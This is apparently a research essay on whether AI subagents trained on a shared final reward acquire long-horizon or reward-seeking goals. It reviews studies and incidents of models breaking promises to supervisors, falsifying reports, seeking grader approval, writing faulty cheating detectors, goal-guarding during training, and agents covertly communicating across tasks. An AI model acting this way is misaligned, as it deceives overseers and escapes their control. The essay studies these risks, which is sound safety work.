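Most requests for a founding date are easy. In a typical case, the company's page gives 1911, another source agrees, and the subagent reports 1911. A subagent with any of the goals below would write the same report and get the same grade, so training on such rollouts can't reinforce one goal over another.

The goals favor different reports when a directory gives 1924. As before, suppose the orchestrator overreacts to caveats, so that explaining the conflict (Report A) produces a correct final answer less often than omitting it (Report B).

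| What the subagent has learned | What it writes when the directory disagrees | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of writing reports that happened to work | Report B, because similar reports preceded good grades | None, or at most the end of the report |
| A wish to do the subtask well | Report A, because it is the better account of the evidence | The end of the report |
| A wish for the whole task to succeed | Whichever report will help this orchestrator find the right answer | The final answer |
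| A wish for reward on the rollout | Whichever report will lead to the best final grade | The final grade |
| A wish for the return on its own action | Whichever report will earn the most credit for itself | The last reward that counts towards the report, which under shared credit is the final grade |

Changing the orchestrator's situation would distinguish a subagent that has the habit from one that aims for the task to succeed. Suppose the orchestrator's prompt says that the orchestrator has forty turns to spare and asks to hear about every doubt. A subagent that aims for a correct final answer now has a reason to write Report A, while one with the habit may keep writing Report B, unless training included similar prompts and gave it a separate habit for them.

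A subagent that wants the task to succeed has almost the same horizon as one that wants reward, because the grade immediately follows the answer, but their goals differ. In the SHARP example about the governor of Virginia, the worker's true report contradicted the answer key. A worker that wanted a right answer would stand by its report, while one that wanted reward would give the key's answer instead if it could guess it.

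Real networks are unlikely to fit any of these descriptions neatly. Mallen of Redwood Research expects the boundaries between such motivations to be blurry, and describes a model that falls between two rows of the table. It thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that the user wants whatever gets rewarded.

### Reward on the episode and return on the action

Mallen distinguishes two ways of wanting reward. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" wants a high reward for the whole set of actions that share it. A "return-on-the-action seeker" wants a high return (the discounted sum of later rewards) for its current action. In Mallen's terms, the two differ in which other actions are an action's "terminal allies", meaning those that unconditionally work towards the same thing. Under shared credit, a subagent that seeks reward on the rollout is allied with the orchestrator and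 all the other subagents, while one that seeks return on its own action has no allies.

When the only reward is an undiscounted one at the end, as in MATPO and WideSeek-R1, the return on an action equals the reward on the rollout. Both motivations then lead to the same behavior, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

A subagent that aims at the final outcome may act differently from one that aims at its own reward once different actions earn different rewards. Suppose a subagent trained under shared credit moves to SHARP, which rewards it with $0.9R + 0.9(R - R_{\text{without}})$ plus a little for valid tool calls, where $R_{\text{without}}$ is the final reward with its report hidden. If the subagent ends its report by saying that nobody needs to check the date, the orchestrator finds the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 30% if the report is hidden. If the subagent leaves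 that sentence out, the orchestrator sends another subagent to check, and the success rate rises to 70%. Hiding the first report would then not change the success rate, because the second report contains the same date. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the subagent's expected reward before the tool-call bonus is 0.81 when it discourages the check and 0.63 when it doesn't.

| The subagent's closing line | Average final grade | Average reward for the subagent |
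|---|---|---|
| "No need to check" | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.81 |
| Nothing about checking | 0.70 | 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.9 × (0.70 − 0.70) = 0.63 |

A subagent that had learned to aim for the best final grade would leave the line out, while one that had learned to aim for the best return on its own report would include it. SHARP would then reinforce including it. As Mallen points out, the update to an action depends on that action's return, so other rewards in the rollout can't preserve a motivation that lowers the return on the subagent's own action.

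Unequal returns don't always create conflicts between actions. With ordinary discounting, for example, earlier actions have smaller returns from a late reward, but no step has an incentive to control the next step's decision. Developers can also create conflicts unintentionally. Mallen gives the example of clipping, which limits how far one update can move each action and so can make the incentives of different actions diverge slightly.

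Mallen doubts that a model would seek return on the action if an action is a single token, because a token leaves little room for computation. A subagent's whole report is a more plausible unit, since one instance writes it in one context for one reader. The two kinds of reward-seeker differ in whose reward counts, but this matters less for the question of horizons than it seems to, because under shared credit both aim at something that happens twenty turns after the subagent has ended.

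### Conflicts between a good report and a good grade

The best argument for expecting a long goal horizon comes from cases like the two founding-date reports, where a better report leads to a worse final answer. In these cases, a subagent earns less reward if it aims to do its subtask well than if it aims for a correct final answer. If such conflicts keep occurring, only goals tied to the final outcome will keep earning high reward without a correction for each conflict.

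How much this matters depends on how varied the conflicts are. Suppose one rollout in ten contains a conflict, and making the choice that suits the final answer raises the success rate by ten percentage points. By the earlier calculation, detecting that difference takes about 400 rollouts with a conflict, or 4,000 in total. If all the conflicts are about caveats, the subagent can get the whole gain from a simple habit of dropping them. But if the conflicts come in fifty unrelated kinds, each kind appears once in 500 rollouts, so learning a separate habit for each takes about 200,000 rollouts. A subagent that aimed at the final answer could gain from all fifty kinds at once, so 4,000 rollouts might still be enough to favour that aim.

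Researchers have begun to express this argument mathematically. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The framework concerns reinforcement learning in general, not delegation. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviors that earn reward without it. With enough variety in training, the reasoning wins even if it is rare at first. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line when the reasoning's initial frequency and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales.

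A rough calculation shows how a line like that could arise. If training spreads a fixed number of rollouts evenly over $N$ kinds of task, a habit useful for only one kind is practiced in $1/N$ of the rollouts, while a strategy that works everywhere is practiced in all of them. A general strategy that starts out ten times rarer than the local habits can therefore make up for its rarity if there are ten times as many kinds of task. This assumes that practice on one kind of task fully carries over to the others, which it may not.

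A behavior's starting frequency strongly affects how quickly training can make it common. For a choice between two options, the gradient from the founding-date example is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the better option. Raising that probability from 1% to 50% therefore takes about eight times as many updates as raising it from 10% to 50%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found a similar pattern in real training. The model's developers measured how common various behaviors were after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, and how much more reward each behavior earned than the alternatives. Together, the two measurements predicted how the behaviors would change in reinforcement learning better than starting frequency alone. The developers fitted the learning constant in their equation to a single run and compared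 the predictions with results from 318 runs.

A developer could apply the same method to subagents by counting how often a model already adapts its report to the orchestrator's purpose before subagent training, and measuring how much better those reports score. The count is unlikely to be zero, because current models have usually already learned to help with whatever a user is trying to do.

However, variety favours general aims over narrow habits, and wanting to do the subtask well is also a general aim, which applies equally to founding dates, park areas and software bugs. Variety alone therefore doesn't favour aiming at the final answer over aiming at a good report. For training to favour the final answer, the two aims must conflict often, putting the report first must substantially reduce the reward, and the conflicts must be too varied for a few habits to cover. Nobody appears to have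 measured how often such conflicts occur in systems like MATPO and WideSeek-R1.

Rewarding outcomes might also favour some ways of thinking over others. In the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argues that training on outcomes strengthens the reasoning patterns that are good at achieving them. Another replies that this depends on the reward function, which could reward a good outcome only if the model reached it by acceptable reasoning. LEAD-RL's filter goes partway towards this, because it gives a harmful report no credit even when the final answer is right. Plain shared credit has no such condition, so a subagent that thinks about what the orchestrator will do with its report gets the full benefit whenever that thinking helps.

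### When one network plays both roles

When the orchestrator and subagent share weights, as in MATPO and WideSeek-R1, the subagent might also acquire the orchestrator's aims without any training pressure on its own reports. The orchestrator is given the user's question and does better if it keeps checking whether each step brings the answer closer. If training builds a mechanism for this check, the mechanism might also be active when the same network works as a subagent, for example when it searches for a founding date.

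How much carries over probably depends on how similar the two roles' contexts are. A MATPO worker's context includes the user's question, so much of what the network learned as planner could apply directly. In WideSeek-R1, a subagent's context may contain only a request for one row of a table. A mechanism for checking progress towards the user's answer would then lack the information it needs, and might come to track progress on the subtask instead.

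It also depends on which role shapes the weights most. In Zeng and colleagues' voting workflow, the aggregator, the role closest to the final answer, dominated the gradient. In a WideSeek-R1 rollout with one lead agent and ten subagents, the lead agent gets one eleventh of the total. In that system, habits learned on subtasks may be just as likely to carry over to the orchestrator and shorten its horizon.

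The little evidence that exists weighs against strong versions of this idea. In MONA's loan task, sharing weights with the decision-maker wasn't enough to change the summaries. Networks can also learn different motives for different settings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that tries to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reasons about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments. The instructions at the top of a subagent's context could similarly distinguish its role from the orchestrator's, so the network could learn a different motive for each.

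A direct test would train a shared network only on the orchestrator's tokens and then use the new weights in both roles. The orchestrator's aim would have carried over to the subagents if they began to adapt their reports to the user's question, and subagents using a network trained for equally long on unrelated tasks did not.

### Why a habit may be enough

If a subagent sees only its subtask, the best it can do is write the report that helps most on average, and it can do that out of habit. More generally, the reward depends on what the subagent does in each context, not on its reasons, so for any goal, some set of habits would earn the same reward. The goal has an advantage only if it helps the subagent act well in contexts that training hasn't yet covered.

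That advantage can grow if the subagent has more information, because it can then fit its report to the user's question. But if there are only two kinds of question, as in the earlier example, two habits are enough to get the whole benefit.

Noise makes a goal harder to learn when the goal depends on rare conflicts. If one rollout in ten contained a conflict, LEAD-RL's comparison run with shared credit would have included only about 440 conflicts. That is barely enough to detect a single ten-point effect, even if the subagent tries both choices equally often.

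A mixture of aims might also earn nearly as much reward as a single aim. A subagent could aim to write good reports but have learned a few exceptions, such as not mentioning directories to an orchestrator that overreacts to them. Mallen calls such a mixture a kludge and accepts that it can earn as much reward as a single-minded reward-seeker. If the exceptions cover most of the cases where a good report would lower the final reward, training puts little further pressure on the subagent to replace its aim of writing good reports.

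Another of Mallen's arguments is relevant here, although it is about schemers, which are models that perform well in training as a means to some later goal. A schemer needs extra reasoning to connect its goal to its present task, and to notice when the task stops serving the goal. If training never exercises that reasoning, the model may lose it and aim only to perform well. A subagent that does its subtask for the sake of the final answer needs similar reasoning. When good reports nearly always lead to good answers, it may lose that reasoning and aim only to write a good report. The argument loses its force if the two aims often conflict, because the subagent would then need the reasoning to get a high reward.

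### Ngo's argument about myopic training

Shortening the training horizon may not stop a subagent from aiming at the final outcome. In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that training an agent to maximise only the reward for its next step doesn't inherently prevent it from behaving in long-term ways. As in MONA, that reward has to include an estimate of what the step will be worth later. The supervisor therefore scores actions by their expected consequences, and one way for an agent to score well is to think about those consequences too.

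Carlsmith's example of the overseer who predicts is about the updates, while Ngo's argument is about the kind of mind those updates might produce. Suppose a judge rates the founding-date report by how much it is likely to help the orchestrator. A subagent that cared about the final answer would score well with this judge, perhaps better than one that cared only about accuracy. A subagent that cared only about the judge's opinion would also score well.

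MONA's results are compatible with this, since the experiments measured behavior and didn't show that the trained models cared only about one step.

### Asking o3 whom it was trying to please

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closest to measuring learned goals. They tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about its grader rather than the users or developers whose wishes the grader is supposed to represent. These motives produce the same behavior when the grader rewards what users and developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed.

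They did this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one way of writing Python code, and that another party prefers the opposite. A copy of the model read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure was the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

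Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the copy's code has feature $f$, and in each case the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. The preferences had to conflict because, when the researchers instilled only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that started using the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please the user.

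The team checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

They then tested four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 on capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between other parties stayed flat or changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.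 The rise was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some of the others.

In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then turns out to need it to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
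| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behavior. Most of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap also widened between checkpoints.

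Models trained to cheat on their tests were also more sensitive to the grader. For a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained this way, the average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. According to a shorter account of the study (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*), this difference fits Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat. The account also notes that a model can cheat without any interest in reward, since it might just have a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped.

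The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on a final score isn't always enough to make a model care about its grader.

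### From a graded agent to a subagent

Højmark and colleagues tested single agents, which do the whole graded task themselves and so don't have to decide which of several grades to care about. A subagent that wants reward does have to decide, and its goal horizon depends on the answer. If it believes the grader will score its report, it will aim for a high-scoring report and ignore what comes later, but if it believes the grader will score the finished task, it will aim at an event twenty turns after its own end. Its motive is the same in both cases, and only its beliefs about its training differ.

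It isn't obvious which belief a subagent would form. Training on the final grade would penalise the wrong belief only when it led to worse results, and a WideSeek-R1 subagent that sees one subtask might never have a reason to doubt that belief. A more capable model may know from its training data how developers train multi-agent systems, and could recognise its situation from the wording of its instructions.

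A developer could adapt the researchers' method to find out by making two copies of a trained subagent. One copy would read documents saying that judges of individual reports prefer dates written as "3 May 1911" and that graders of finished tasks prefer "1911-05-03". The other would read the reverse. Both would then write ordinary reports, with no sign of a grader. A subagent that seeks the final reward should use the format it believes the final grader prefers, while one that seeks a good score for its report should use the format it believes the judge of reports prefers. If neither belief made a difference, the subagent might be working from habit, or it might care about the task and regard date formats as unimportant.

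To separate those, the developer would need a choice that matters to the task, such as whether to mention a conflicting source. The orchestrator's instructions could make the conflict relevant in some trials and irrelevant in others, while the subtask stayed the same. Comparing checkpoints from before and after training with shared credit would show whether the final grade had changed how the subagent makes that choice. Running the test with and without the user's question in the context would show how much of that change depends on knowing what the report is for.

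Such a test would describe the subagent only at the time of the test. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that motives of this kind are unstable, and that even selfish, unambitious ones could become more coordinated and long-term during deployment, through channels such as shared context. A subagent has at least one such channel, because its report goes into the context of an instance that keeps running.

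## Whether the horizon reaches past the final grade

Once a grader has marked the answer about the two companies, the orchestrator and its subagents have all ended, and the training program moves on to other questions. A subagent could still have had goals about what happens after that, such as wanting later copies of the model to score well or wanting the printed answer never to need a correction. Ordinary training does little to create or remove such goals.

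### Most training scores each task alone

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for long office tasks, describes the usual arrangement, in which each episode can include text from several subagents but receives only one reward, for the outcome of that task. Occamy's developers don't train directly on the subagents' text. MATPO and WideSeek-R1 also score each rollout on its own answer. If the founding-date subagent left a note that helped with tomorrow's question, that help would not change today's grade or the update to the note's tokens.

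Some developers deliberately extend credit across attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, a method in which a model makes $N$ attempts in a row and earlier attempts get credit for later ones. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from the rest of the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return from a later attempt $m$, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a discount between attempts. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.9, a first attempt that gets no reward but is followed by a success with a reward of 1 has a return of 0.9. Between attempts the model writes a reflection, and LaMer trains that reflection on the reward from the next attempt.

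*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also uses repeated attempts at one task and keeps the transcripts of all earlier attempts in the model's context. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train models for agents that solve a long sequence of different tasks in one environment and update their own context as they learn about it. A developer who gave subagents credit for later tasks in this way would deliberately extend the subagents' training horizon. The harder case is one where the developer means to reward only the present task.

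### A prisoner's dilemma against the next time step

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test for that case. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
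| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. If training discounted the next reward by a factor $\gamma$, cooperating would earn a higher discounted return whenever $\gamma$ was above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so training counted only each choice's immediate reward. An agent that still learns to cooperate fails the test, because its training has responded to a benefit that the designers meant to exclude.

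Agents trained with plain REINFORCE passed, almost always learning to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own updates still counted only the immediate reward.

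One reason is that the copying step can favour learners that do well over periods longer than a single update. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying step with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the reward summed over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training could favour cooperation even when it copied learners at every step. Krueger and colleagues give the example of five cooperators, one of which starts to defect. The defector earns 0.5, so the program copies it over one of the others. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected at the previous step, so the program overwrites the original with the copy. One step later both defectors earn −0.5 while the three remaining cooperators earn 0, so copying now favours cooperation.

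Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any copying. In this version, the agent kept an average of the rewards that had followed each action. It chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher average. It settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of the first five runs, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs overall.

The averages explain how this can happen. While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting until it overtakes the average for cooperating. The agent then defects several times in a row, but each defection after the first earns −0.5, so the average for defecting drops and the agent goes back to cooperating. Its estimates of what each action is worth include the benefit of having cooperated earlier, even though it never represents the next step.

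To produce this failure, the researchers set the previous choice to "cooperate" and gave the agent one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. But once cooperation appeared, it was stable and still persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tested rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. Rotation prevented the Q-learning failures and removed most of the cooperation under population-based training. But it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced larger changes in users' interests.

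### What the test implies for GRPO

GRPO is a close relative of REINFORCE, which passed, and it discourages a rollout from helping others on the same question. Suppose rollouts can affect one another, perhaps through a shared cache, and one rollout in the earlier group of eight helps another, raising the number of right answers from two to three. The advantage of each right answer then falls from +1.73 to +1.29, and that of each wrong answer from −0.58 to −0.77. The helper's own advantage falls whether its answer was right or wrong, because it has raised the average it is compared with. If it helps a rollout on a different question, its advantage doesn't change.

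However, developers also select models outside GRPO. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how a model could come to care about later episodes, points out that engineers tuning a training setup are a kind of outer loop. A developer might keep whichever version of a model does best over a month of work on one codebase. That choice would favour subagents that leave the code in good order for later tasks, even if no single update did. But this selection is weak, because picking the best of eight versions supplies at most three bits of information, compared with the thousands of updates that produced each version. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether this kind of tuning is strong enough to matter.

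A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge about how agents reason, unlike Krueger and colleagues' agents, whose whole policy in the reinforcement learning test was one number. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that even a model trained only to predict the next token might pursue long-term goals if it adopted functional decision theory. On that theory, an agent chooses as though it were also choosing for every copy that reasons the same way, so it might do worse on one example to make later ones easier. *Non-myopia stories* disputes the general idea, arguing that training would select against such cooperation whenever it lowered the immediate reward.

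One of the designers of the prisoner's dilemma test later proposed running it on language models. Describing the game in a prompt would be easy, but a model that cooperated might only be imitating the people in its training text. Fine-tuning the model inside the game on immediate reward alone would give a clearer result. No one seems to have published a run of this version on a recent model.

### Goals that outlast the task by accident

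A subagent could also acquire a goal about later events even if no update responded to those events. Carlsmith uses "training-gaming" to mean trying to score well because scoring well serves some other purpose. He distinguishes two ways such beyond-episode goals can arise, depending on whether training-gaming helps create them.

In the story he considers more common, the goal arises for unrelated reasons and happens to correlate with high reward. The main argument for expecting this is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire when the five minutes are up. Similarly, a subagent could learn to want the user to have the right founding date, which would give it a reason to care about a correction that a newspaper prints two years later.

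Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as the training program does. It might count tokens or tool calls, while events in calendar time define the episode. A subagent can count its own four turns but can't see how long the orchestrator will take, so it seems more likely to learn a goal that ends with its report, or one with no definite end, than a goal that ends exactly at the final grade.

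Training does penalise such a goal when it leads the model to give up reward. Carlsmith's example is a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The equivalent for the founding-date subagent would be to use a turn to ask the business directory to correct its entry. Training would soon discourage this if it often made the subagent miss the right answer, but a small loss could go undetected for a long time. And a goal that never changes what the subagent does before the grade loses it almost no reward.

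Developers can look for long-term goals by offering the model a choice between reward now and more of what it wants later, then training it not to wait. Carlsmith thinks this is most promising before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, a model with a long-term goal might take the reward now to keep that goal from being trained away.

The other route depends on training-gaming. If a model knows it is in training and has a short-term goal that doesn't earn the highest reward, training could change the goal to the intended one. It could also extend the goal's time horizon, so that the model wants to survive training and scores well for that reason. But gradient descent makes only small changes, so each step toward the longer horizon would have to raise the reward. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting the synapses of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family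 until he cares chiefly about the far future. No tiny adjustment seems likely to do this, but he doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve in large networks are unreliable.

### Longer episodes

Carlsmith thinks beyond-episode goals become somewhat more likely as episodes get longer. A model trained on month-long episodes still gets no direct pressure to care about the year five trillion, but it gets more practice at predicting distant consequences and develops more habits of attention that a long-term goal could use. He also has a vaguer intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes.

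For the founding-date subagent, the twenty turns that shared credit adds may take only minutes, so on Carlsmith's reasoning they should have little effect on whether it has goals beyond the grade. The effect could be larger when an orchestrator works for days, because the subagent's training would then depend on consequences days away.

Replacing the final grade with a forecast might not be safer in this respect. Carlsmith argues that when an evaluator rewards short-term behavior for its expected long-term results, noise in the forecast makes it harder to distinguish between the long-term goals that training might be instilling. For example, a judge who predicts that a report will help the user for years can't check whether it does, or what else the subagent's goal would lead to.

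Isolation may also make long-term goals less natural during training. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* is about goals spreading between instances through long-term memory. In the discussion of that paper, one participant argues that almost nothing a model does in training affects the world after the episode, whereas in deployment its work persists and later instances build on it. Another replies that the timescale of selection is what matters, and that lasting files or code probably make only a small difference to the model's psychology. If the first participant is right, a subagent's goals could become longer-term once its reports have lasting uses.

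### Caring about other copies

A subagent that wants reward could want it for more than its own rollout. Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen (2026) compare on-episode reward-seekers, which want reward only on the current episode, with beyond-episode reward-seekers, which want it for a larger "self", such as every instance running on the same weights.

Woodruff and Mallen suspect that models may start out with the larger self. The text a model learns from usually refers to an AI by a single name, and developers train it to have one consistent character. In one transcript, a model asked to write instructions for a cheating detector wrote faulty ones, although the detector wouldn't be used on that episode. Woodruff and Mallen call this weak evidence, since researchers had made the model prone to cheating.

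Their main argument is that training removes the larger concern when episodes interact. Suppose a model cheats on a task and then, in a separate episode, can earn reward by confessing. If it wants other instances to use the same trick, it has a reason to keep quiet, but then it forfeits the reward for confessing. Or suppose several instances work on one codebase and each gets a score for its own subtask. An instance that stops to help another has less time for its own work. Leaving hints for future rollouts can also reduce reward, because it uses up actions and a monitor may notice.

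These losses of reward could narrow the model's motive to its own episode, or teach it to "goal-guard", meaning to act like an on-episode reward-seeker during training so that training leaves its wider motive intact. Woodruff and Mallen think narrowing is more likely. The two motives are so similar that changing the model's idea of its "self" might be enough to turn the wider one into the narrower one. Opportunities to help other instances are also easy to find in training, so a model with the wider motive would keep losing reward by taking them. However, a goal-guarding model would try to pass its developers' tests, while an on-episode reward-seeker would have no reason to care whether it is deployed.

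For models in the near future, they tentatively give these credences, on the assumption that the model is one of the three types:

| Type of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only on its own episode | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond its episode and protects that goal | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond its episode and doesn't protect that goal | 20% |

The figures don't estimate how likely a model is to seek reward. They also depend partly on an expectation that training episodes will interact and that each instance will usually get a reward for its own subtask, since scoring subtasks gives less noisy feedback than scoring the whole project.

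### How shared credit changes the argument

MATPO and WideSeek-R1 don't reward instances that way. Woodruff and Mallen don't work out how shared credit affects their argument, so what follows is an inference from it.

Suppose the orchestrator has sent a second subagent to find the other company's founding date, and the first subagent comes across that date during its own search. It can ignore the date or spend some effort passing it on. Assume that the two reports are right or wrong independently, and that the final answer is right only if both reports are.

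| What the first subagent does | Its own report is right | The other report is right | The final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other date | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Passes it on | 88% | 75% | 66% |

With a subtask reward, helping lowers the first subagent's success rate by two points, so training discourages it. Under shared credit, the same help raises the reward by twelve points, so training encourages it, and the penalty that was supposed to narrow the subagent's concern no longer applies within the rollout.

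Shared credit doesn't necessarily make a subagent care about later tasks. A subagent that wants reward only on its own rollout would pass the date on, and so would one that wants every copy of the model to succeed, so training on this choice doesn't favor either. They behave differently only when helping someone outside the rollout takes effort away from the rollout itself, as when a subagent uses a turn to leave a hint for copies working on other questions. The pressure that Woodruff and Mallen describe therefore remains between rollouts. If the developer keeps rollouts completely separate, even that pressure disappears, and the only drawback of a wider concern is the reasoning the subagent wastes on it.

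For subagents trained mainly under shared credit, the 55% should probably be somewhat lower, although the argument doesn't determine by how much. Most of the difference should go to the 20% group, because a motive doesn't need protecting if it doesn't lower reward in training.

### Help that crosses between tasks

An incident in July 2026 suggests that cooperation can spread beyond the setting where it was beneficial. During an evaluation at OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks found unauthorised ways to communicate. Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some of them risked failing their own tasks to help the others. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised collaboration began as a generalisation from training exercises with a collaboration tool, in which working with other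 agents was beneficial.

*Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes a more specific cause. If each agent in a group submits an answer and all of them receive the sum of the scores, training can reward an agent for giving up its own chance of success. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of success, and one can abandon its task to raise the other four to 20%. Its own expected score falls by 0.1, but the group's rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The post suggests that agents trained this way kept making such sacrifices when OpenAI scored them separately, because they were repeating what had worked in training. This explanation rests on a guess about how OpenAI allocated reward.

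The post excludes ordinary subagents from this explanation because they submit no answer and so have no score to sacrifice. A commenter thinks this dismisses them too quickly. Subagents trained on the orchestrator's outcome, as in WideSeek-R1, might learn to follow whatever instructions they find in their surroundings, because doing so usually served the final reward. They could then give up their own score when another agent told them to, without weighing the benefit to the group. Agents should sacrifice their scores when told to if the commenter is right, or when they estimate that the group would gain enough if the post is right. The commenter finds examples of both in the incident.

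Neither explanation requires a goal about the future. An agent that helps another agent working beside it may care about more than its own task, or may only have a habit of helping, but it doesn't necessarily have a long horizon. To show that its goal extends past the final grade, we would need cases where the benefit arrives only after the agent's own task has been graded, and where the agent stops helping once it learns that no benefit will come.

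## Whether short-running workers can be expected to stay myopic

The case for expecting short-running workers to be short-sighted has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worker runs only briefly.
2. Its training responds only to what happens during its run.
3. A model's goals don't reach much further than its training does.
4. So the worker has no stake in later events and no reason to scheme about them.

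The argument concludes that the worker has myopic goals, meaning it doesn't care about anything that happens after its last message. This argument fails for the founding-date subagent because shared credit makes the premise about training false. Researchers' versions of the argument are stronger because they don't depend on how long a single worker runs.

### A week or a month at most

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and was the senior author of *MONA*, gave one version of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. When the interviewer raised the worry that inaccurate feedback will accidentally train AIs to deceive people, Shah agreed that this could easily happen. But he doesn't expect developers to train on attempts that last a year, and he guessed that training might cover "a week or a month at most". He therefore expects a model trained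 this way to look for ways to get a high score by the end of that period, whereas wanting to take over the world would require a much longer-term goal.

In a written introduction to the interview, Robert Wiblin gives the limit as "for now, we're running it over a week at most", but in the transcript Shah was guessing about future training and allowed for a month.

A commenter makes a similar argument in reply to Steven Byrnes's essay *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*. Byrnes argues that almost all the reward functions in the literature will eventually produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to seize power. The commenter replies that any reward is based on what the AI did over a limited time T, so sneaky behaviors should be "desired inasmuch as they pay out within time T". In the commenter's view, T is currently too short for an AI to be rewarded for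 seizing power.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases his argument on the task instead of the reward. He proposes building AI as many services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. Self-preservation and acquiring resources help with almost any long-term goal, but for a bounded task, he writes, pursuing them "would offer no net benefit, and indeed, would waste resources". His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. He repeats the point in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "Bounded tasks don't engender convergent instrumental goals".

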